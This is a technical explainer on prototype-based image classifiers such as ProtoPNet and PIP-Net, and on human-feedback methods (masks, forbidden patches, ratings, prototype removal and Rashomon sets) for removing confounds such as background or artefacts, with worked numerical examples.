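# Human feedback on prototypes to remove confounds in prototype networks

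## How a prototype network comes to rely on a confound

A prototype network is an image classifier that scores each class by how closely parts of an image match stored examples, called prototypes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of birds. The network assigns a picture to a species because one part of it resembles the head of a known bird of that species, another part the wing, and so on. These comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the classification. People explain most other image classifiers afterwards, often with heatmaps from a separate method, and those heatmaps may not match the classifier's calculation.

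A prototype sometimes shows something that should not affect the decision, such as a strip of sky behind the bird, a coloured calibration patch beside a mole, or text in the corner of an X-ray. Such a feature is a confound, or shortcut, if it correlates with the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. A person who spots one can mark it, and several research groups have built ways to feed that judgement back into the model. It is hard to know whether the feedback removes the confound from the model's decisions or only from the prototypes it displays.

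### From image to class score

ProtoPNet begins with a backbone, the convolutional layers of an ordinary image network, which turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. For bird pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid is 7 by 7. Each position holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one region of the picture. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, so a network for 200 species has 2,000 prototypes.

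The network computes the squared distance d² between a prototype and each of the 49 feature vectors, and converts each distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is exact. With ε at 0.0001, an exact match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7, so only close matches score high. The 49 similarities make up the prototype's activation map, which can be enlarged to the size of the picture to give a heatmap of where the prototype matches. The network then keeps only the largest of the 49 values, so a match in the corner counts as much as one in the middle.

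In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity score of 3.954 with a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 with a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The last layer, which is linear, multiplies each similarity score by a weight and sums the products for each class. At the start of training, a prototype's weight is 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. On these two prototypes alone, the photograph would score 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 as a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 as a Brewer's sparrow. A softmax function turns the class totals into probabilities.

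Training has three steps, which can repeat. The first step trains the backbone and the prototypes together while the last layer stays fixed. It adds two losses to the usual classification loss. The clustering loss pulls at least one feature vector of each training image close to a prototype of the image's own class, and the separation loss pushes feature vectors away from the prototypes of other classes.

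Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same class, so each prototype corresponds to part of a real photograph that people can look at. The displayed patch is the smallest rectangle around the most activated 5% of pixels in the source image. Finally, the last layer trains alone, under a penalty that drives the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies mostly on evidence for a class and less on evidence against other classes.

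Some of the medical work uses PIP-Net, a later design that Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) built to give prototypes that look more coherent to people. PIP-Net uses each channel of the backbone's output as a prototype, whereas ProtoPNet stores explicit prototype vectors. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) calls PIP-Net's arrangement indirect. At every grid position, a softmax across the channels makes their values sum to one, which pushes each patch towards a single prototype. Each prototype's presence score, between 0 and 1, is the largest value in its channel.

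Most of PIP-Net's last-layer weights are zero and none are negative, so a prototype can never lower a class's score. For example, a prototype with a presence score of 0.9 and a weight of 5 adds 4.5 points to its class. If an image contains nothing relevant, every class scores close to zero and the network can abstain.

PIP-Net learns its prototypes in a preliminary phase without any labels, by matching two altered copies of the same image, so it forms prototypes for features irrelevant to the task. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) found a prototype for text in the upper right corner of hip X-rays after this phase, in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*. Such a prototype is harmless as long as its last-layer weights are zero, so one has to check those weights to know whether it affects the class scores.

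### A blue square on every auklet

In *IAIA-BL*, a study of mammograms, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) describe confounding as a model's use of wrong information or reasoning, even when its decision is correct. Some confounds are natural, meaning they were already in the data. In a public collection of skin images, for example, half of the images of benign lesions include a coloured calibration patch, while none of the images of malignant lesions do. Experimenters plant other confounds so that they know exactly what the model should ignore.

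*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard illustration. Every training image of one seabird, the crested auklet, contains a blue square, and no image of another species does. The square is close to ideal for minimizing the training losses. It looks the same in every auklet image, whereas heads and wings vary with pose and light, so a prototype on the square easily achieves a low clustering loss. The separation loss is also low because the square never appears with other species, and the square predicts the label perfectly.

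Projection may worsen the network's reliance on confounds. Bontempelli and colleagues noticed that on confounded data it tended to move prototypes closer to the confounds, and they switched it off in their experiments to avoid disadvantaging the ordinary ProtoPNet they were comparing against.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the auklet class has one prototype on the square and one on the plumage. Each prototype counts only towards its own class, with a weight of 1.

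| Photograph | Square prototype | Plumage prototype | Auklet total | Albatross total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auklet with square | 6.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | Auklet |
| Auklet without square | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Albatross |
| Albatross with square | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | Auklet |

The network classifies the training images correctly, but on other images it misses auklets that lack the square and labels any bird with a square an auklet.

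The weak plumage score in this example is realistic. Once the square separates the auklets from everything else, learning a good plumage prototype would reduce the training loss only slightly. Bontempelli and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on data of this kind and found that both prototypes of a class matched the coloured square, because the standard losses don't keep prototypes of the same class apart. When they added a loss term to keep them apart, one prototype still matched the square and the other matched something irrelevant.

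ProtoPNet's automatic pruning step is poorly suited to removing confounds. It removes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, because Chen and colleagues observed that such prototypes usually show background. The blue square would not be pruned, because all of its nearest patches come from auklets. The more closely a confound follows one class, the less likely this step is to remove it.

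### What a person can correct

Human feedback on prototypes assumes, as Bontempelli and colleagues state, that a confound influences a ProtoPNet's output only if the prototypes pick it up. The architecture supports this assumption because the last layer receives only the similarity scores. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of research on these models, lists this design among the reasons people consider ProtoPNet interpretable. The argument for feedback is therefore that if the network uses the blue square, some prototype must respond to it, a person going through the prototypes will see it there, and correcting that prototype will correct the decision.

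The design guarantees only the first step of that argument. Someone still has to recognise the confound from a displayed patch, and the backbone that produces every feature vector is still an ordinary neural network whose workings nobody can inspect. Testing the premise therefore requires removing the confounded prototypes and checking whether the predictions still follow the confound. Checks on whether explanations match the model are rare, at least in medicine. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 core papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Of these, 26 offered explanations by parts or by cases, and four tested whether the explanations were faithful.

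Researchers have tried four main forms of feedback:

- An expert can draw a pixel mask, or fine annotation, over the relevant region of a training image, and training then penalises prototypes that respond outside it, as in the mammography work of Barnett and colleagues.
- A user can mark an image cut-out as a forbidden patch, which prototypes must not match, or as a valid patch, which they should go on matching; this is the method of Bontempelli and colleagues.
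- People can rate prototypes, as in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023), where up to 500 ratings train a reward model (a second model that predicts the human score) to guide changes to the network.
- A user can delete a prototype, most simply by disabling it, which means setting its last-layer weights to zero and leaving everything else alone.

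In *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025), users sorted a prototype's patches into two groups, so that a prototype that mixes, say, throats and heads can be split in two. This is related to patch marking, but it is meant to make the prototype clearer, not to remove a confound.

These forms of feedback differ a good deal in how much work they take. A mask covers only one image, while a mark on the blue square should apply wherever the square appears, so Bontempelli and colleagues argue that one such mark is worth several masks. In their medical study, Nauta and colleagues prefer deletion for a similar reason, since masks often take more of physicians' time than a project can get.

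### Measuring whether the confound has gone

Much of the evidence comes from one collection of bird photographs, CUB-200-2011, usually shortened to CUB-200. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes the collection, which has 11,788 pictures of 200 species from the photo site Flickr, about 60 for most species. Crowd workers filtered the pictures and marked a box around each bird and the positions of 15 body parts. The dataset also has masks that outline the bird. These are especially useful for studying confounds because a computer can use them to check whether a prototype responds to the bird or to the background. Many backgrounds are natural confounds, since some species mostly appear against sea, sky or branches.

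On CUB-200 pictures cropped to the bird, single ProtoPNets reached between 76.1% and 80.2% accuracy, at most 3.5 points below ordinary networks with the same backbones. For all such figures, the network may have already seen some of the test images during pretraining. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large collection used to pretrain most of these backbones.

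The usual measure of whether a prototype responds to the right region is activation precision, which Barnett and colleagues devised for mammograms:

activation precision = (pixels in the prototype's top 5% that lie in the relevant region) / (all pixels in its top 5%)

In an activation map of 100 by 100 pixels, the top 5% is 500 pixels. If 400 of them fall on the bird, the activation precision is 0.8. A prototype that activates on a blue square beside the bird would score close to zero. The formula does not divide by the size of the relevant region, because a head prototype should find heads and should not be penalized for ignoring the wings.

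Bontempelli and colleagues changed the formula to weight each pixel by its activation. If the 400 pixels on the bird have an activation of 5 and the 100 on the background have an activation of 1, the score is 2,000 / 2,100, or 0.95 instead of 0.8. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

Activation precision measures where prototypes respond, which is not quite the same as measuring how much they affect the classification. Barnett and colleagues average it over prototypes without regard to their last-layer weights. Ten prototypes could average 0.9 with nine entirely on the bird and one entirely on the confound, and that one might have most of the last-layer weight.

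Accuracy measures a network's decisions directly, but it doesn't reveal reliance on a confound when the test images share that confound. If the auklets in the test set also carry blue squares, a network that relies on the square and one that relies on plumage can both classify every image correctly. Barnett and colleagues encountered this problem when they first applied ProtoPNet to mammograms. Validation accuracy was high, but the model was using medically irrelevant regions.

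Bontempelli and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose by adding coloured squares only to the training images of three of five bird species. Every network they compared came close to a perfect F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the training images. On the test images, which had no squares, the ordinary ProtoPNet scored well below one trained without the squares.

A successful correction may lower accuracy on confounded test data, because the network loses a cue that works there. To test whether the network relies on the confound, an experimenter has to break the link between the confound and the label in the test images, either by removing the square from the auklets or by adding it to the albatrosses.

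## Corrections that retrain the prototypes

The simplest way to correct a prototype on the blue square is to delete it, but Bontempelli and colleagues give two reasons why this can fail. If the rest of the network then continues training, another prototype can learn the square, because it still predicts the label. If only the last layer trains, the class must rely on its remaining prototypes, which are often as weak as the auklet's plumage prototype. Three research groups have instead changed the training so that prototypes move from the confound to something more useful.

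### Masks drawn before training

In IAIA-BL, a radiologist marks the relevant pixels in a small subset of the training images before training starts. Barnett and colleagues used 30 such images in their mammography study. Each annotation becomes a mask with the value 0 at relevant pixels and 1 everywhere else. The training loss then gains a new term, the fine-annotation loss. For each annotated image it adds two sums:

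own-class sum = Σ ‖mask × activation map‖, over the prototypes of the image's class

other-class sum = Σ ‖activation map‖, over the prototypes of all other classes

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared values. In the own-class sum, the program enlarges the activation map to the size of the image and multiplies it by the mask pixel by pixel. This sets the map to zero wherever the radiologist marked the image as relevant, so the sum penalizes a prototype only for matches elsewhere. The other-class sum has no mask, so it penalizes a prototype for one type of lesion for any match on an image of another type, even in the middle of the lesion. This encourages each class's prototypes to find features that the other classes lack.

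Ignoring the enlargement, suppose a prototype's activation is 3 at one position on the lesion, 4 at one position on a text label and 0 everywhere else. If the prototype belongs to the image's class, the mask removes the 3, so the penalty is 4. If it belongs to another class, both activations count and the penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

In addition to the 30 fine masks, radiologists had drawn a rectangle around every lesion. On images without a fine mask, the loss penalises activation outside the rectangle. Each training batch combined 75 of these images with 10 finely annotated ones.

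IAIA-BL isn't strictly feedback on prototypes, because nobody looks at a prototype before drawing the masks. The advantage is that the loss penalises everything outside the relevant region, including confounds that no one has noticed. But it can't discourage a confound inside the region, such as a marker line drawn across a lesion.

The loss applies while the backbone and prototypes are trained together, so it can change the features as well as the prototypes. Projection then follows as in ProtoPNet and can use a patch from any training image of the class, with or without a fine mask.

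Barnett and colleagues trained the full model in 50 hours on one GPU, but the radiologist's time is scarcer than computing time. *ProtoMask* (2025) replaces the expert with a general-purpose segmentation model, which divides each image into regions for the prototypes to learn from. This saves expert time, but the segmentation model doesn't judge whether an object is valid evidence, so it can outline a blue square as neatly as a wing. Le and colleagues consider it an open question whether weaker supervision, such as the text of medical reports or a few expert masks, can keep prototypes away from shortcuts.

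### Marking patches, round by round

ProtoPDebug, the method of Bontempelli and colleagues, starts from a trained network and the prototypes it has actually learned. Each round goes as follows:

1. For each prototype, the program finds the training images that activate it most (five in the bird experiments, ten for chest X-rays) and shows the user where it activates on each.
2. The user marks an activation as confounded, marks it as particularly good, or does neither.
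3. The program cuts out the box that contains 95% of a marked activation, or several boxes if the activation is in separate places. It passes the cut-out through the backbone and stores the result as a forbidden or valid patch.
4. Once the user has gone through all the prototypes, the network trains again with two additional losses.

The rounds of correction continue until the user finds no more confounds. One round may not be enough, since a prototype corrected for one confound can come to represent another. In one of the bird experiments, the sea appeared as a new confound after users had marked other backgrounds.

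The user can forbid a patch for one class or for all classes. Snow, for example, may be good evidence for the class "winter" but not for "wolf", so a user would forbid it only for "wolf". An artefact of the imaging process is never valid evidence, so a user would forbid it for every class.

The forgetting loss pushes prototypes away from forbidden patches. For each class, it takes the highest similarity between the class's prototypes and the patches forbidden for that class, then averages these values over the classes. It uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula with a much smaller ε of 0.00000001, which penalizes close matches more heavily. The table shows how much one offending prototype adds to the loss in the planted-confound experiment, which used five classes and a forgetting loss weight of 100.

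| Squared distance to the forbidden patch | Similarity | Added to the loss (100 × similarity / 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | 368 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 48 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 14 |

These numbers are large compared with the classification loss, which is only about 1.6 for a network that guesses at random among five classes. A prototype on a forbidden patch therefore dominates everything else in training.

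However, the pressure falls off quickly. About 90% of the total reduction between squared distances of 0 and 1 comes between 0 and 0.1. A prototype at 0.1 still has a similarity of 2.4 to the forbidden patch, which is higher than the 1.4 that the clay-coloured sparrow scored against the Brewer's sparrow's head. The prototype may therefore avoid most of the penalty while still responding noticeably to the confound.

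The number of classes matters too, because the loss is an average over them. With 200 classes and the same weight, an exact match would add 9 instead of 368. A problem with more classes would probably need a larger weight.

The remembering loss does the reverse for valid patches. For each class, it pushes up the lowest similarity between any prototype and any valid patch. Taken literally, this rewards making every prototype match every valid patch, which would be a poor outcome if one patch shows a head and another a wing. Bontempelli and colleagues used the loss sparingly, switching it off for the birds and giving it a weight of 0.01 late in the chest X-ray work, where confounds were so common that the network had trouble finding anything else. The loss helped there, giving an F1 score of 0.54 in the final round, compared with 0.40 without it.

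Bontempelli and colleagues first framed the correction more strictly, as finding the network closest to the old one whose prototypes respond little or not at all to the forbidden patches. That is hard to optimise, so they replaced the limit on those responses with a penalty. Their final loss adds the forgetting and remembering losses to the ordinary ProtoPNet loss. It has no explicit term for staying close to the old network, and it allows a prototype to match a forbidden patch if the match reduces the other losses enough.

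### Why a marked patch may carry over to other images

The claim that one mark is worth several masks depends on what each records. A mask lists pixel positions in one picture. In the planted-confound experiment, the coloured squares appeared at random positions, so a mask for one auklet photograph does not help locate the square in the next.

A forbidden patch is a point in the space of feature vectors, with no position in the image, and the forgetting loss compares prototypes with it directly. A prototype that moves away from that point should match the square less strongly in every photograph, wherever the square is. The loss applies at every training step, whichever images are in the batch.

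The difference is one of degree. A prototype serves every image of its class, so a penalty on one masked photograph also changes how it responds to the others. But with only a few masks, the clustering loss on the unmasked photographs keeps pulling the prototype back towards the square.

How well a mark carries over also depends on the backbone. The stored vector comes from a cut-out, whereas feature vectors from a whole photograph also reflect their surroundings. The two should be similar for a flat coloured square. They may be less similar for foliage or water, which look different in every picture, so a user may have to mark several examples.

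In an appendix, Bontempelli and colleagues show that the two kinds of loss are closely related. They describe the forgetting loss as a version of ProtoPNet's separation loss that runs over classes instead of individual images, and in which a person chooses what the prototypes should avoid. They also argue that the own-class sum in IAIA-BL is bounded, up to a constant, by the strongest activation on any irrelevant part of the image, so it works like a separation loss restricted to irrelevant parts. On this account, both methods constrain the prototypes in similar ways, but ProtoPDebug doesn't need full masks and can apply one judgement to a whole set of images.

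### A frozen backbone and no projection

In the ProtoPDebug experiments, Bontempelli and colleagues froze the pretrained backbone so that training would mainly change the prototypes. The backbone therefore still encoded the coloured squares exactly as before, and the correction largely moved prototypes to other features. Freezing the backbone makes the forgetting loss easier to interpret, because a stored patch keeps its meaning while the prototypes move. But the experiments don't show what would happen if the backbone were trained too, as it is in ProtoPNet and IAIA-BL. It might then learn to represent the confound in a new way that is far from the stored patch.

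The freeze may also have affected the comparison with IAIA-BL, in which ProtoPDebug did better with far less supervision. The appendix describes training only once, for all the methods. If the freeze also applied to IAIA-BL, its mask loss could not reshape the features as Barnett and colleagues intended.

Bontempelli and colleagues also trained without projection, because it pulls prototypes towards confounds. Without projection, a prototype no longer equals a feature vector from a real training image, and the patch shown to the user is only one that the prototype matches well. They themselves say that projection is how ProtoPNet keeps prototypes understandable. Regaining that property in the corrected network would require turning projection back on, and the experiments don't show whether the correction would survive.

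ProtoPDebug takes little time and effort at the scale of these experiments. Each run took between 5 and 30 minutes on a machine with two GPUs, for problems with at most 20 classes, and the users only had to click. It takes longer on larger problems. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) tested it against their own method on a network for 200 bird species, with planted squares in 100 of them. One retraining pass took 94 minutes on average. Validation accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 points, but with a standard deviation of 10.4, so some of the corrected networks were much worse than the original. They also note that retraining with a penalty doesn't guarantee that the network will meet the user's request.

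### Learning from ratings

Many prototypes are neither clearly forbidden nor clearly valid, such as one that covers half a wing and some sky. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, ICML 2024) presents R3, which uses ratings from 1 to 5 instead. Raters see a photograph with a prototype's activation map on top. They choose a base score according to how much of the activation overlaps the bird, and can then add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the highlighted body part is.

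Six crowd workers rated each of 700 combinations of image and prototype, for a total of 4,200 ratings. Li and colleagues averaged the six scores for each combination, used 500 of the combinations for training and kept the rest for testing. They then paired the training combinations and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than half a point. This turned 500 averaged ratings into about 49,000 comparisons, although these are far from independent.

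The comparisons train a reward model, which takes an image and an activation map and outputs a reward between 0 and 1. It learns through the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts two rewards into the probability that people prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(reward A) / (exp(reward A) + exp(reward B))

Rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, give a probability of 0.60. On comparisons made from the held-out ratings, the model chose the option people preferred 90% of the time.

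R3 then corrects the network in three steps. The first, reweighing, makes small adjustments to prototypes with a low average reward. For each training image of the class, it finds the prototype's closest match, and it moves the prototype so as to increase this sum:

Σ reward / (100 × d² + 1)

A match with a reward of 0.8 at a squared distance of 0.01 contributes 0.4, and would contribute 0.8 if the prototype moved onto it. A match with a reward of 0.2 can contribute at most 0.2, so the largest increases come from moving the prototype towards well-rated matches. This does little to help a prototype that is entirely on the background, because its closest matches are all background too and have low rewards.

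Reselection deals with those cases by replacing any prototype whose average reward is below a threshold or that duplicates another prototype of its class. The program tries random patches from training images of the class until one has a high enough average reward. In a network with a VGG-19 backbone and 2,000 prototypes, reselection replaced 384 prototypes and reweighing adjusted 644.

Finally, the network retrains with the ordinary ProtoPNet loss so that the backbone and last layer fit the new prototypes. The table shows results on CUB-200 for networks with ten prototypes per class. It uses the activation-weighted version of activation precision, given as a percentage.

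| Backbone | Accuracy before | Accuracy after reweighing and reselection | Accuracy after retraining | Activation precision before | Activation precision after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6 | 50.4 | 79.6 | 63.1 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7 | 58.1 | 80.2 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 56.4 | 80.3 | 71.5 | 83.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6 | 54.7 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 89.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |

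Accuracy fell by 17 to 27 points after the first two steps, which Li and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the new prototypes and the rest of the network. Retraining restored it, and four of the five networks ended up slightly more accurate than they began. The prototypes mostly did not drift back to the background during retraining, even though the ordinary loss contains no reward term. Averaged over these five networks and a sixth with five prototypes per class, activation precision was 73.2 at the start, 86.1 after the first two steps and 86.8 after retraining.

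This is good evidence that R3 moves prototypes onto the birds, but much weaker evidence that the networks stopped using the background. The test photographs have the same associations between species and habitat as the training photographs, and Li and colleagues didn't test the networks on birds with swapped backgrounds. They also report that the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.60, but R3 was built to increase it.

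The correction lowered accuracy when it was based on few ratings and raised it when it was based on more. An ensemble of the uncorrected networks reached 82.9%. After the correction, the ensemble reached 77.7% with 100 ratings, 80.2% with 200, 83.1% with 300 and 84.4% with 500. Li and colleagues also had to train a new reward model when they moved from birds to cars.

Ratings of single images miss some faults. A prototype that highlights the head in one photograph and the tail in another can score well on both, and several highly rated prototypes may highlight the same part of the bird. Raters may also penalise a prototype for using a valid cue, such as texture or contrast, because it looks odd to them.

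### Changing the training data as well

All three methods leave the confound in the training data, where it still predicts the label. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses the feedback to weaken that association. Its method, CBDebug, works with PIP-Net and with some models that use verbal concepts instead of image patches. The user looks at the ten patches that activate each prototype most strongly and marks the prototypes that don't show the object. CBDebug removes these prototypes from the last layer but keeps their activations to measure how much of the confound each training image contains.

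It then gives each image a weight. To do this, it makes a copy of the data with the labels shuffled, so that the confound and the label are no longer related. A second classifier learns to tell the shuffled data from the real data, using only the label and the activations of the marked prototypes. If η is the probability it assigns to an image being from the shuffled set, the image's weight is η / (1 − η).

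In a task where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, a waterbird on land is rare in the real data but common in the shuffled data, so η might be 0.8 and the weight 4. For a waterbird on water, η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. The program also pastes patches of the marked prototypes into low-weight images without changing the images' labels, so an image of a waterbird on water may gain a patch of bamboo. The whole network, including the backbone, then trains on the altered and reweighted images.

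Enouen and Galhotra had six computer science graduate students mark prototypes. They used two datasets: Waterbirds, which has artificial backgrounds, and MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the confound is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. They measured accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of label and background where the network did worst. This measures how much the network's decisions rely on the confound, since a network that classifies by background will misclassify waterbirds on land.

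| Correction to PIP-Net | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Removing marked prototypes | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Removing them, then ordinary training | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| Forgetting loss, as in ProtoPDebug | 71.6 | 52.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Removal brought a small gain, but ordinary training afterward erased most of it. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the confound leaks back into the network when it trains again on the same biased data. R3 also ends with ordinary training on the original data, so the confound could return there too, and R3's good activation precision doesn't rule this out.

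The forgetting loss made no difference to the worst group on either dataset. This is a poor result for ProtoPDebug, but the comparison used an adapted version. PIP-Net has no stored prototype vectors to push away from a patch, so the adaptation penalized the activations of the marked prototypes instead. The backbone was also free to change.

CBDebug did best on both datasets, although its results varied between sessions, with standard deviations of 4.3 and 3.1 points. The corrected networks still relied on background. On Waterbirds they averaged 93.7% accuracy overall, 14 points higher than their accuracy on the worst group. CBDebug also treats a marked prototype as invalid for the whole task, so, unlike ProtoPDebug, it can't forbid snow as evidence for wolves while allowing it for another class.

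## Corrections that delete, split or reweight prototypes

Retraining the prototypes takes time, and the confound can return in the process. Other corrections leave most of the network unchanged, and the simplest ones change only the last layer.

### Disabling and refitting

A program can disable a prototype by zeroing its last-layer weights. The network still compares the prototype with every image, but the similarity score no longer contributes to any class score. In a traditional ProtoPNet, every prototype slightly influences every class (*Beyond L₂*, 2026), so the program has to zero the prototype's weights for the other classes as well as its own.

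Disabling a prototype takes effect at once, and restoring the old weights undoes it. However, disabling does not strengthen the remaining prototypes. In the invented auklet example, the class had a strong prototype on the blue square and a weak one on the plumage. The table shows the auklet totals after a program disables the square prototype, and then after it also raises the plumage prototype's weight from 1 to 3.

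| Photograph | Albatross total | Auklet total at first | Square prototype disabled | Plumage weight raised as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auklet with square | 2.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Auklet without square | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Albatross with square | 5.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Disabling alone corrects the albatross, but the network then misclassifies both auklets, including the one it got right before. With the larger plumage weight as well, it classifies all three photographs correctly.

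A program can find such weights by refitting, which means retraining the last layer while the backbone and prototypes stay fixed. In a ProtoPNet this is a logistic regression on the similarity scores, as Bontempelli and colleagues note. Refitting can't move a prototype onto the square. But the training images still contain the square, so if a remaining prototype also responds to it, refitting is likely to raise that prototype's weight.

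Refitting also has to keep the disabled weights at zero, and Donnelly and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. The first penalises the weights of the removed prototypes. A weight can then stay above zero if it reduces the classification loss by more than the penalty, and they found that prototypes that were supposed to be removed still influenced the class scores. The second, which they call hard removal, fixes those weights at zero and optimises only the others.

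In PIP-Net, a disabled prototype can still affect the class scores indirectly. It stays in the softmax, which makes the prototype values at each grid position sum to one, so it can still reduce the values of the other prototypes. Suppose a patch of an X-ray contains both text and bone, and the text prototype has a value of 0.8 there, which leaves 0.2 for the bone prototype. The bone prototype stays at 0.2 after the text prototype is disabled, although it might have reached 0.9 without the text. The text can therefore lower the score of a class that the bone prototype supports, unless that prototype matches another patch better.

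### Describing all the good last layers at once

Refitting produces a single corrected last layer, and the user must wait for a new one after each change. Donnelly and colleagues built Proto-RSet to avoid this wait. It describes in advance all the last layers that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one, so the user can choose among them.

The method relies on the Rashomon effect, the observation that many different models often perform about equally well on the same task. The Rashomon set contains all models whose training loss is below a chosen limit. This set is too complicated to compute for a whole prototype network because the loss depends very irregularly on the backbone. Donnelly and colleagues therefore take one trained network, fix its backbone and prototypes, and vary only the last layer.

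Each training image then reduces to a list of similarity scores, and the problem becomes logistic regression. The loss is now convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl, so gradient descent can find the best weights, w*. Near the bottom of the bowl, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss of any other set of weights, w:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The expansion would normally include a term for the slope, but the slope is zero at the minimum. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. If θ is the highest loss the user will accept, the Rashomon set contains every w for which

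½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − loss(w*)

This inequality describes an ellipsoid centred on w*. With two weights it is an ellipse, and the calculations are the same with 2,000 weights.

A network with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes has 400,000 last-layer weights, so its Hessian has 160 billion entries and would take up 640 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Donnelly and colleagues give 5.12 terabytes, but that figure seems to be in terabits. They shrink the Hessian to 16 megabytes by connecting each prototype only to its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights. Each prototype then has a single weight, so setting that weight to zero removes the prototype completely.

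Donnelly and colleagues computed these ellipsoids for three datasets and six backbones. Each took less than 20 minutes once the original network was trained, and removing a prototype then took at most a few seconds.

### What it costs to remove a prototype

To remove a prototype, Proto-RSet intersects the ellipsoid with the plane where that prototype's weight is zero. The intersection is an ellipsoid with one fewer dimension, so Proto-RSet can remove more prototypes the same way. The centre of the new ellipsoid is the last layer with the lowest approximate loss among those that don't use the prototype. It is therefore close to the result of hard removal, but Proto-RSet calculates it directly instead of training.

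An example with two prototypes of the same class shows how this works. Suppose the best weights are 2 and 1, and the Hessian has ones on its diagonal and a number h in the other two positions. If the weights change by d₁ and d₂, the loss rises by

½ (d₁² + 2h·d₁·d₂ + d₂²)

Removing the first prototype fixes d₁ at −2. The expression becomes ½ (4 − 4h·d₂ + d₂²), which is smallest when d₂ = 2h. The second weight therefore moves to 1 + 2h, and the loss rises by 2(1 − h²).

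| h | Second weight after removal | Rise in loss with the second weight left at 1 | Rise in loss with the second weight adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.00 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 0 |

The second prototype can replace most of what the first one contributed when h is 0.8, but very little when h is 0.2. If the limit allows a rise of 1, Proto-RSet can remove the first prototype when h is 0.8 but not when it is 0.2.

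The value of h depends on how often the two prototypes respond to the same images. In the derivation by Donnelly and colleagues, each training image contributes this amount for two prototypes of one class:

similarity to the first × similarity to the second × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the class. Similarities of 3 and 2 contribute 1.5 if p is 0.5, but only 0.06 if p is 0.99. So h is large when both prototypes are very similar to the same images and p is close to 0.5 for those images.

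Removing a prototype therefore has little effect on the network's predictions when another one carries the same information, which may be the confound. If both prototypes of a class matched the same coloured square, as in the experiment by Bontempelli and colleagues, and always gave identical scores, h would be 1. Removing the first would then raise the second's weight to 3 and leave every class score unchanged. The user would see one fewer confounded prototype, but the network would rely on the square as much as before.

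Large shifts of this kind occur in real networks. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one least auklet prototype from a network trained on CUB-200, the weight of another rose from 5.0 to 9.0. In a second example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, which they describe as fairly different. A shift is harmless if the weight moves to a prototype of a wing or a beak, but the user has to re-examine the prototypes whose weights have grown to find out.

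Removing every copy of a confound can raise the loss by far more than the sum of the increases from removing each copy alone. With h at 0.8, removing only the first prototype raises the loss by 0.72, and removing only the second raises it by 0.18. Removing both raises it by ½ (4 + 3.2 + 1) = 4.1. If both prototypes are on the blue square and the loss may rise by at most 1, Proto-RSet can remove either one but not both.

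### When the program says a prototype can't go

If the plane doesn't meet the ellipsoid, no last layer without the prototype has an approximate loss within the limit. Proto-RSet then reports that it can't remove the prototype, as happened with one prototype in a skin-lesion network.

This warning can prevent an unexpected loss of accuracy, which disabling and refitting alone don't do. But it applies only to the existing backbone and prototypes, the training data and the chosen limit, and it doesn't show that the prototype is valid evidence. If every auklet in the training data has a blue square, the square is essential for a low training loss, and a prototype on it can look as indispensable as one on a beak.

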